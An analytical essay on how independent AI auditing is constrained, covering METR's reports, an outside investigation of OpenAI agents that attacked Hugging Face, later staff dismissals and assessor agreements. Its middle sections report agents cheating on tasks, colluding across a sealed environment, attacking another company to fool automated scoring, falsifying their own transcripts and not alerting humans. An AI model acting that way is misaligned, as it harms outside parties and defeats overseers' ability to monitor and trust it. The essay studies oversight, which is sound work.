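An invented example shows how this can mislead. Five companies join an assessment, and the auditor finds that their monitoring catches 90%, 85%, 80%, 75% and 40% of harmful behaviour, an average of 74%. The fifth company reads its private report and withdraws. The auditor then publishes results for the other four, with an average of 82.5% and a worst score of 75%. Every published number is correct, but a reader who assumes the four represent the industry will think that even the weakest monitoring catches three quarters of harmful behaviour.

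METR's account gives no sign that any company left, but a reader could not tell if one had. Readers therefore can't conclude from the four names that METR examined only these companies, or that the companies that stayed were typical.

Silent exit matters much more for METR's reassuring finding than for its alarming one. If agents at the four companies could have started operating without permission, evidence from a fifth company would not change that. But the finding that agents could not have withstood a determined shutdown applies only to the companies that stayed, and a company where METR had found the opposite would have had an obvious reason to leave. Silent exit is also slightly unfair to companies that never joined, because readers can't distinguish them from companies that joined and withdrew.

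The option to withdraw could have influenced the report even if no company used it. Until a company had approved its first fact, it could withdraw over a disclosure dispute, and METR would have had to leave its work on that company out of the public report. METR knew this, so an honest wish to keep the company in the report could have made METR more accommodating, much as the risk q of losing access did in the earlier arithmetic.

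### What the companies removed

METR states at the top of the report that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR decided what was important, which it calls a subjective judgment. It noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It did not note the removal of some "interesting pieces of color" that supported key claims.

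A reader therefore can't assume that a passage without a redaction notice is complete. The test also covers only the question METR was asking, which was about the risk from rogue agents. For example, if a company removed evidence that it had broken a promise to its customers, METR could properly have left the removal unmentioned as long as it made no difference to that risk, even if the evidence might have mattered to a regulator.

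Small removals can also add up. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's monitoring is poor, which is odds of 1 to 4. The company has removed five independent incidents from the report, each only 1.5 times as likely to occur if the monitoring is poor as if it is good. Together, the incidents would multiply the odds by 1.5^5, or about 7.6, raising the reader's estimate from 20% to about 65%. An auditor who considered them one at a time might fairly judge that none was highly relevant.

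METR had seen whatever the companies removed, so it could take that material into account in its conclusions. The removals are a problem for readers who want to check whether METR weighed the evidence sensibly, or who start from a different view of the companies.

METR also set a "relatively high bar" for which redactions it pushed back on, so it may have let some pass that it considered unnecessary. Readers therefore can't take a redaction as a sign that METR accepted the company's need for secrecy. Company staff who notice that an auditor rarely objects also have little reason to limit the redactions they request.

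### Criticisms and comparisons left out

METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" for judging the risk. By itself, cutting claims that are both weak and barely relevant is ordinary good editing.

METR mentions only unflattering claims when describing what it cut. If it cut weak criticisms but kept equally weak praise, the report would make the companies look better than the evidence did, even though each cut was reasonable. METR had criticised Anthropic for much the same thing that month, when the company followed up only the alarming answers to its staff survey. METR may have cut weak praise just as readily, but its account doesn't make this clear. Readers therefore can't assume that METR had no doubts about something just because the public report doesn't criticise it.

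METR also tried not to invite salient comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. Its confidentiality rules don't fully explain this choice. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) tells staff to base comments about companies on public information and to avoid blanket judgments, such as that no company has anything close to a certain ability. But it lets staff make specific comparisons between models' test results, and its ban on blanket judgments exempts official communications, which surely include a published METR report.

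A better reason to be careful about ranking the companies was that METR had tested Anthropic's monitoring from the inside and found weaknesses. A ranking that used this result could have put Anthropic at a disadvantage for letting METR look, by placing it below companies whose monitoring was untested. Readers who build their own ranking from the report face the same problem, since a company that approved the release of more incidents may look worse than one that approved fewer.

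METR found that the companies' monitoring systems varied in quality, so the lack of a ranking isn't evidence that the four companies were about equally safe. If one company was much worse than the others, a conclusion about all four spreads the blame, and customers, employees and lawmakers put less pressure on the worst company to improve.

### METR's defence

METR wrote, "We stand by our claims and conclusions even in light of these considerations". By its own account, relationships affected the design of the process and some smaller judgment calls, but the findings about risk hold. That would still count as a mild form of capture under the definition in the first section, because METR made some decisions in the companies' favour for reasons other than evidence. The decisions METR describes were mostly about what to publish, and nothing in its account indicates that it came to believe something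 false.

METR also argued that the terms were a meaningful improvement on earlier ones, and its history supports this. After early tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, METR said it had not audited either model, because the work was under confidentiality agreements and METR had no right or responsibility to disclose what it found. By 2025 it was publishing its evaluations, but OpenAI had to approve them. Lucas Sato, a METR employee, said METR's report on GPT-5 had been redacted to remove details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato added that the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone, and that the report was not meant as robust formal oversight.

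In November 2025 METR evaluated another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, on similar terms. It published a summary of OpenAI's assurances, including that nobody had artificially suppressed relevant abilities and that no known evidence directly contradicted METR's main results. METR had not independently verified these assurances but assumed for its assessment that they were true. For the joint report, METR had access to more non-public information, and no company had to approve the final text.

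METR wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability, and that future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and the public. It had a reason to accept weak terms at first, since a company risks less by joining if it can leave quietly. The public may also learn more from a report on four companies that could have left quietly than from a report on one that could not. Nobody outside the negotiations knows how many companies would have refused stricter terms.

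### The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation

The improvement did not carry over to METR's next evaluation for OpenAI. On 26 June 2026, about five weeks after the joint report, METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve. As with Anthropic in 2025, METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was only meant to catch leaks. METR reported that the review did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone, and that it was free to publish any part based only on information that was public by then. But OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

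That right covered an important part of the evaluation, because METR's own measurement had not produced a usable result. METR usually measures the length of software task at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up, for instance by extracting hidden information about the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

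| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | About 11 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40) |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours (95% interval: 13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR considered none of these numbers robust. It relied instead on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research. It also judged that the model had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement.

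If OpenAI's private scores had shown a sudden jump instead, METR's conclusion would have been alarming, and OpenAI could have blocked it to the extent that it depended on those scores. The reassuring conclusion needed the same approval, but OpenAI had no reason to refuse. As with silent exit, readers see the reassuring result without knowing whether the opposite result would have been published. METR reports no interference, so the worry is hypothetical for this model, but the evaluation is weaker evidence than it would have been if METR had held a firm right to publish bad news.

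METR defended the arrangement as a useful way to try out the mechanics of outside evaluation without the friction of formal oversight. It also warned that the public shouldn't interpret the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

### Whether disclosure repairs the damage

METR's openness about the joint report helps readers correct for some of these problems more than others. Readers who know about silent exit can correct for it fairly well by applying the reassuring half of the conclusion only to the four named companies. They can't do the same for the missing criticisms and unmarked redactions, which probably favour the companies by an unknown amount. They can only trust the whole report a little less, including the parts that deserve full trust.

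It would have helped if METR had reported how many companies began the process, how many redactions each one requested, how many of those METR contested, and how many unflattering claims it dropped. Reporting how many companies began would have broken the promise that companies could leave silently, but METR could have given the other numbers without revealing any secrets. In March, it had already published a more detailed account, listing the objections that disappeared after Anthropic revised its sabotage report.

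Disclosure also informs only the people who see it. METR's launch thread said that the companies could approve non-public evidence but "had no editorial control". This was accurate about the final text, but people who read only the thread would not have learned that a company could quietly leave or that METR had held back some criticisms. In its update for supporters, METR described the report as the most rigorous independent assessment of its kind and emphasised that it could state its conclusion without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. Those caveats were probably about the evidence, not the terms of publication, but the update still did not mention that companies could leave quietly or that there were limits on noting redactions.

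An auditor that had wholly adopted the companies' interests would hardly have volunteered all this, and METR deserves credit for it. But the footnote did the companies little harm, because it exposed METR's compromises to criticism without identifying which company had asked for what. A reader who commented on the executive summary argued that "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." The comment overstates one point by leaving out METR's explanation that the missing criticisms were weak and not very relevant. It seems right that the companies have more bargaining power, and an auditor's disclosure of that imbalance does not correct it.

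Later events give little reason to think that disclosure alone improves the terms. OpenAI still had approval rights in June. In August, METR used nearly the same redaction statement for its investigation of OpenAI's agents. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces that statement. In October, Anthropic gave up its right to block METR's publications. This was a real improvement, but Anthropic kept the right to redact them and used it heavily in November.

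The November agreement did let METR disclose what access it had received, that Anthropic had redacted material, and whether its findings depended on that material. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR used this right to warn that the public had to rely on METR's judgment more than was ideal. Readers still could not see the redacted evidence. thezvi endorsed a stronger remedy, the writer Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic so that lawmakers could read METR's full report of about 100 pages and judge the evidence for themselves.

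## The outside investigation of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sealed environment, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not learn what its agents had done until a week later. When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI contacted it as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were the intruders, and said so publicly the next day.

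On 29 July, OpenAI (2026) updated its first public statement to announce that METR and Redwood Research would assess how the models had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, who was under contract to METR. OpenAI planned a two-day visit and later invited them back twice, for a total of six days on its premises. Their 91-page report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own.

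The investigators had to work out what had happened from records that only OpenAI held, whereas METR had a written argument to criticise when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports.

### Seven questions and eighteen days

The investigators agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether ExploitGym had contributed to the misbehaviour. The first six resemble questions METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh.

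The question was fair, and the answer was useful. An estimated 30–40% of the programs in ExploitGym are impossible to break into by the permitted route, and agents with impossible tasks tended to look for ways to cheat. But it was also the question most likely to place part of the cause outside OpenAI. METR's earlier list had included how such behaviour arises in training, which would have traced part of the cause to OpenAI itself. The agreement excluded that topic, along with OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs.

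OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. It chose the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then, which matches both Hugging Face's account and the records the investigators read. But agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood, which took part in the investigation. In *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a New York Times story reprinted in The Indian Express, he argues that the later break-in is probably more important for judging how severe the incident was.

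The end date also weakened the evidence about the days before it. OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator powers that would have made it relatively easy to delete or edit messages. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the record, but they had no transcripts from those last days, so they could not check.

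### What the investigators could reach

METR had recently asked for outside researchers to lead or review such investigations, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

At OpenAI, the investigators could not run the main model, an unreleased research system behind about 95% of the activity. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution after the model had attacked another company, but it meant that nobody outside could repeat the test with one condition changed, for instance by giving the same model only solvable exercises and seeing whether it still joined in. The investigators could study what the model had written and done but could not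 determine by experiment which circumstances had mattered.

The investigators could not search OpenAI's data systems directly, so they requested datasets, which staff retrieved. They also asked to speak with people working on the incident, and talked in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. These insider experts explained how staff had put the datasets together and gave their own impressions of the agents' behaviour. The investigators describe them as forthcoming, and nothing in the report suggests that any of them misled anyone.

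The agreed scope limited the value of such help. In one conversation, a researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why so many of them accepted assignments from agents they had no instructions to work with. An outsider would have struggled to find this lead alone, but following it was out of scope, so the published report includes the remark and leaves the possible explanation untested.

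### From 285 transcripts to 1,196

The most important evidence was a set of transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought. The investigators' understanding changed a great deal as OpenAI supplied more transcripts.

| Visit | What OpenAI supplied | What the investigators could establish |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 selected transcripts, then about 200 more; the full message record late on the last day | Too little for confident conclusions |
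| 5–6 August | An explanation of how staff had chosen the roughly 285 transcripts | The set held only a minority of the attack activity |
| 15–16 August | 1,196 transcripts found by a simple search, some of them already in the first set | The combined set covered the great majority of message-board activity |

OpenAI's staff had picked the first 285 or so by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web domain or of the vulnerabilities the agents had used. A security team would naturally do this to find out how intruders got in. The method seems unlikely to have been meant to flatter the company, since it selected the agents that had most obviously done something wrong. But it could easily miss agents whose part in the attack had left fewer of those signs.

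At first, the investigators did not push especially hard for more data. On 3 August they sent OpenAI a proposal for wider data, but said they were happy to proceed with what they had if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose that option, saying that collecting the rest would take substantial extra time.

On their second visit, the investigators checked whether the transcripts were complete by comparing them with the message board, a separate record of the same events. If the transcripts were complete, every message's author should appear in them. The investigators drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to its author. Fifteen were about the attack on Hugging Face, and they could trace only three of those. OpenAI searched more carefully and traced six. It then repeated the check with 2,000 random messages, about 300 of them clearly about the attack, and concluded that the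 transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

OpenAI sent the investigators this unflattering result and invited them to return. For the third visit, it selected transcripts by a rule that left staff almost no discretion. It supplied every ExploitGym transcript from the two models between 7 and 13 July that contained the message board's address followed by the two letters that began agents' messages. Together with the earlier selection, this came to about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators drew another 100 messages, traced 93 of them to the exact actions that had produced them, and found a likely author for six of the remaining seven.

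### What tracing can and cannot catch

This check let the investigators estimate how much data was missing, whatever the reason. Until then, they had to rely on OpenAI's description of how it had chosen the data.

The formula for METR's interviews at Anthropic applies better here, because the messages were sampled at random, whereas the interviewees volunteered. If a company withheld the transcripts behind 5% of all messages, an auditor who traced 100 messages would have a 99.4% chance of noticing. If it withheld those behind 1%, the chance would be 63%. If it removed the transcript of one agent out of 1,200, and that agent had sent an average number of messages, the chance would be about 8%. Random tracing would therefore probably reveal that a company had withheld many transcripts, but miss the removal of a single embarrassing one. To catch that, an auditor would do better to trace the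 most influential messages on the board.

The investigators concluded that the agents in their final set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the relevant activity on the board. That is a reasonable best estimate, but the sample alone doesn't quite establish it. One of the 100 sampled messages was untraced, so a standard 95% confidence interval allows for a missing share of up to about 5%. The investigators estimated that they could read a bit over 90% of the activity, since many transcripts had small gaps or broke off early.

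OpenAI also supplied both records. If somebody had removed both an agent's messages and its transcript, no message would have been left without an author. There is no sign that anyone did this, and it would have taken much more effort than handing over a favourable selection. Still, a stronger check would compare OpenAI's data with a record OpenAI does not control, such as Hugging Face's own logs.

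The additional transcripts changed the findings as well as the confidence in them. On the third visit, the investigators learned that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts by appearing to run one command while running another. This was one of the most worrying discoveries of the inquiry, and a report based on the first two visits would have missed it. The investigators found clear evidence of falsification in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases they saw were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

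### OpenAI's model as the analyst

Three people could not read more than a thousand transcripts in six days, and a single transcript was often many millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) long. The investigators therefore delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that METR had evaluated in June. OpenAI let them use the model for free, which they estimated was worth about $400,000, and had raised their usage limit tenfold by the third visit. It also gave them a version without the safeguards that had blocked some of their work on hacking.

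METR took no payment, in line with its general policy. The free credits were used for the investigation and did not enrich anyone, so they are a weak reason to suspect a bribe. But they gave OpenAI control over how fast the investigators could work and which of its models they could use.

GPT-5.6 Sol also made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators were relying on the audited company's product to interpret the behavior of other copies of itself and of a related model.

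The analysis contained plenty of ordinary mistakes. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data for an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called the effort a "slop-vestigation", after the slang for careless AI output. The analysis was hard to check because it ran to more than a thousand pages and short excerpts made little sense without context.

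The analysis agents also often adopted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent-sounding label. The first analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second one review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the plan. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" in the story The Indian Express carried.

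This bias only partly favours OpenAI. Charitable readings would suit the company by making the agents seem less deceptive, but the investigators also worried that the summaries exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were, which would not be in the company's interest.

The investigators also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately deceived them. During the incident, it had cooperated with other agents in activity that it identified as unwanted in its own reasoning, and reading thousands of pages about such cooperation might have made it more likely to cooperate in this way again. The investigators noticed no specific lie, but said they were not confident they would have detected one.

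The weakness matters most for findings that something was rare or absent. The investigators could show that agents considered falsifying a transcript by finding and reading some examples, but showing that agents rarely tried to hide from humans required a search that would have caught the exceptions. Their report concludes that such attempts were rare, based on scans by GPT-5.6 Sol and similar impressions from OpenAI's researchers. But an earlier scan for deception by the same model had missed the falsified commands. The reassuring conclusion may be right, but it deserves much less confidence than the alarming findings.

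An analyst model from another developer would have had less in common with the agents under study, but OpenAI would have had to let it process confidential transcripts, which is a much bigger request than free credits.

### Thirty excerpts and several drafts

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could give a general description of the scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The published report states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR's joint report on four companies gives much the same assurance.

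The limit on quotations affected readers most. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 raw excerpts from the agents' chains of thought. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version. The investigators paraphrased others and marked them as paraphrases. The agents wrote in a clipped jargon of their own, so paraphrasing them requires interpretation, and readers can't check that interpretation against the original. The investigators left out one excerpt because it was not among the thirty and they were too unsure of its meaning to paraphrase it. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model, and the investigators noted the removal where it occurred.

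OpenAI commented on successive drafts between 2 and 24 August, and the investigators responded with corrections and with edits to "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". After its first review of Anthropic, and again after its June evaluation for OpenAI, METR had said that the company's review of the draft had not changed its tone. It could not say so this time. Some of the feedback must have improved the report, because the investigators were piecing together a complicated event in a hurry. But a change of emphasis or tone seldom comes with a new fact to justify it, and without the drafts or a list of changes, nobody outside can tell how much milder the final version is.

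OpenAI could read the outside investigators' work while preparing its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which acknowledges that their assessment informed its analysis. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it was published, and their scope did not include confirming its claims.

The investigators admitted in a footnote that they were concerned their report might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future, and that this concern had affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stood by their substantive claims.

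This is close to the restraint in the earlier arithmetic, but here V, the value of future access, also included any outside investigator's access to other companies. If a harsh report led Google or Meta to keep outsiders away from its next incident, the public would lose those investigations too. Replacing METR with an auditor that had no ties to OpenAI would not remove this pressure as long as companies can refuse access. METR and Redwood had such ties, including a separate review of OpenAI's monitoring that overlapped with the first two visits, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

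### Whether the inquiry was independent

Some readers objected to calling the investigation "independent". One who commented on the investigators' summary argued that no other industry would use the word for an inquiry whose subject could redact the report, withdraw the computing credits and decide whom to invite next time. Another thought the investigators should have publicly withdrawn once they realised that the agents had begun coordinating before the transcripts under review started. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, told the New York Times that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though the makers of those systems also care about their intellectual property.

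The investigators replied to some of this in advance. They wrote that OpenAI had shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, answered their questions during an unusually busy period and supplied more data when they asked. They called the exercise "an excellent precedent". Platformer pointed out that OpenAI had no legal duty to reveal so much. Without the restricted inquiry, the public would probably have had only OpenAI's own report. Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) finds the outsiders' report far more revealing than OpenAI's. OpenAI's report mostly confirmed what was already public, and Forlini noted that it left out even the agents' messages that OpenAI staff had shown at a security conference a few weeks before.

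The investigators also published findings unfavorable to OpenAI. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack took part in it, many after reasoning that it was outside their task. Across all the transcripts, the investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried to. They also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it, and not, as was commonly believed, to steal answers, which they could already produce.

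These findings are strong evidence that OpenAI did not get the report it would have written for itself. But they cover only what the models did. The agreement kept the investigators from examining what OpenAI's staff had done: who had judged the test environment safe, what the monitoring should have caught, and whether the repairs were adequate. OpenAI wrote in its own report that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, which was the closest thing to a criticism of its handling of the incident. An outside investigator with the power to set the questions would probably have started with that handling.

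## Staff dismissals and assessor agreements at OpenAI and Anthropic, autumn 2026

Within three weeks of the report on the Hugging Face attack, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside auditors much better terms than the investigators had worked under. The report had alarmed staff as well as the public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned a few days after it came out, warning that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance that their products would wipe out humanity, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal story.

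In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to stronger independent assessment. Embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could observe training, speak with staff and examine how Anthropic built and used its models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi recounts that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same promise in response on 12 September.

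At the end of the month, executives from Nvidia, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which included a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Mishandling Of Sensitive Information* reported criticism that it relied heavily on voluntary self-regulation.

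Altman had promised a particular level of access, but the accord required only that there be an auditor. OpenAI could therefore comply with the accord without providing the access he had promised.

### The dismissals

On 1 October, the same week as the accord, OpenAI said it had fired three employees for mishandling sensitive information outside its established procedures. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* named them as Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. All three worked on safety, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

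OpenAI had been looking for the source of a leak. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, had claimed that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. According to the Journal, security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set messages to disappear in chats with an outside safety researcher on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Balesni said the company's investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked on the August investigation under contract to METR, as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies being the source, and the three researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI.

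Korbak said a manager told him verbally, without giving details, that he was dismissed for the way he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real cause was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he understood as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email, and that she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier. She had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem.

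OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". In their statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they referred to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, but did not say what it was. A spokeswoman later told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

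These facts fit several explanations. One or more of the researchers may have leaked something serious, or OpenAI may have used a minor breach to get rid of critics. Or it may have enforced a real rule against conduct it would have overlooked a few months earlier. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three described their conduct as within "the working norms of the time". OpenAI's written findings, or its records of how it had treated other staff who used Signal, could distinguish between these explanations. By late October the researchers said they still had no written account of what information they had supposedly mishandled.

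### How fear reduces what an auditor learns

Even if OpenAI was right to fire all three, the dismissals could make its remaining staff less useful to auditors, because those staff did not learn what the offence was. If a company says it fired someone for sending a model's design to a competitor, other employees know what to avoid. OpenAI's staff knew that three colleagues who dealt with outside safety groups had lost their jobs, and that one of them said the reason was his contact with METR. A careful employee would have to avoid everything that might have been the offence, including conversations that OpenAI would have welcomed.

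Auditors would probably lose volunteered information first. A nervous employee can answer a direct question truthfully but leave out facts the auditor did not know to ask about. The August investigators, for example, got their lead about agents trained to collaborate from a remark in conversation.

The interview formula from METR's first Anthropic review gives a rough idea of how large the effect might be. If a fifth of the informed staff would expose a misstatement, fifteen random interviews have a 96% chance of finding it. If fear reduces that share to one in twenty, the chance falls to 54%, and the auditor would need about 65 interviews to get back to 96%. These shares are invented, but a real auditor could not easily tell whether fear had lowered the share, because fifteen interviews that reveal nothing look much the same either way.

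Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties and raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand, he is in a dispute with the company, and no survey of staff is public. OpenAI said that many of its researchers already worked productively with outside safety organisations. Even if nobody was afraid, METR had lost a contact who knew how OpenAI had gathered the evidence on the attack.

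The letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups, so that "no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are" (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). OpenAI could write such rules without revealing anything about the three cases. A research leader told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations.

### What whistleblower law protects

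An employee who speaks to a private auditor gets little help from whistleblower law, which mostly protects reports to the government or to the employer. For staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco, the most relevant law is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025. As enacted, it forbids developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against employees who report dangers, but it protects only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe.

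The law also protects them only if they tell the state's Attorney General, federal authorities, a person with authority over them, or a colleague in a similar safety role who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. Outside auditors such as METR are not on the list, so an employee who reports that the company is hiding a dangerous failure could be protected if they tell the Attorney General but not if they tell METR. California's general whistleblower statute covers more workers, but it protects reports of broken laws, and much of what worries safety researchers is legal.

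This gap already existed in 2024, when more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. About half signed anonymously, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). OpenAI pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline". A hotline can help an employee who already knows that something is wrong, but it is less useful to one who wants an auditor's opinion of an odd fact, because the company receives the report.

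Lawmakers could add approved auditors to the list of people to whom staff may safely report. A company could offer similar protection by contract, promising not to punish an employee for answering an assessor's questions truthfully. In either case, an employer could still fire someone for passing secrets to a journalist or a competitor. Proving the reason for a dismissal would remain difficult, although the California act helps. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the decision, the company must prove that it would have acted anyway for legitimate reasons.

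### METR's proposal

On 14 October METR published its own proposal for studying the danger that AI agents escape human control. It divides the work into three questions: whether incidents involving agents inside a company point to worse problems that training may have hidden, whether agents could do serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

METR wanted investigators experimenting on unreleased models to have roughly the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions. It also asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story published by CNA.

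Employee-level access is a useful standard because employees can follow a lead without negotiating for each new dataset. With that access, the August investigators could probably have found the transcripts on their first visit instead of receiving them from OpenAI on their third.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors on 16 November, the day California sued it over the Hugging Face attack. According to the company, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). The company linked the agreements to its commitments under the accord but, as thezvi noticed, did not mention Altman's promise.

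| Assessor | What it will examine | How long | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone could detect it | Four months, with a team of six | OpenAI must confirm what staff say before Apollo can publish it, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
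| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Tied to that run; a second study is under negotiation | Narrower than METR's proposal, as OpenAI acknowledges |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | A continuing collaboration | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Even Transluce's six weeks is much longer than the six days the August investigators had on OpenAI's premises. Apollo will look at training as well as finished models, whereas the August agreement excluded the role of training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four subjects, the first of which is whether training gives models a reason to subvert control.

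According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce will review how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and attempts to cheat the scoring, instead of relying on those tests. A good result on a poor test is weak evidence about a model, and an auditor who sees only the results cannot tell whether the test is poor. But the ban on public results about internal models is a serious limit, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mostly on an internal model.

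Goodfire's work seems closer to consulting than to auditing. It uses interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it processes text, to find and fix problems during training. Its researchers will publish some findings, but the main purpose is to help OpenAI. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it still has an interest in staying on good terms with a company that might pay billions for it. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* outlines OpenAI's protocols, which include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

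OpenAI has considerable influence over who its assessors are and what they assess. Mother Jones reported that in many cases the company approves each member of a team. It may have a good security reason to reject someone, but an auditor who wants a project to go ahead might not propose a researcher who has sharply criticised the company, and a list of approved names would not show that.

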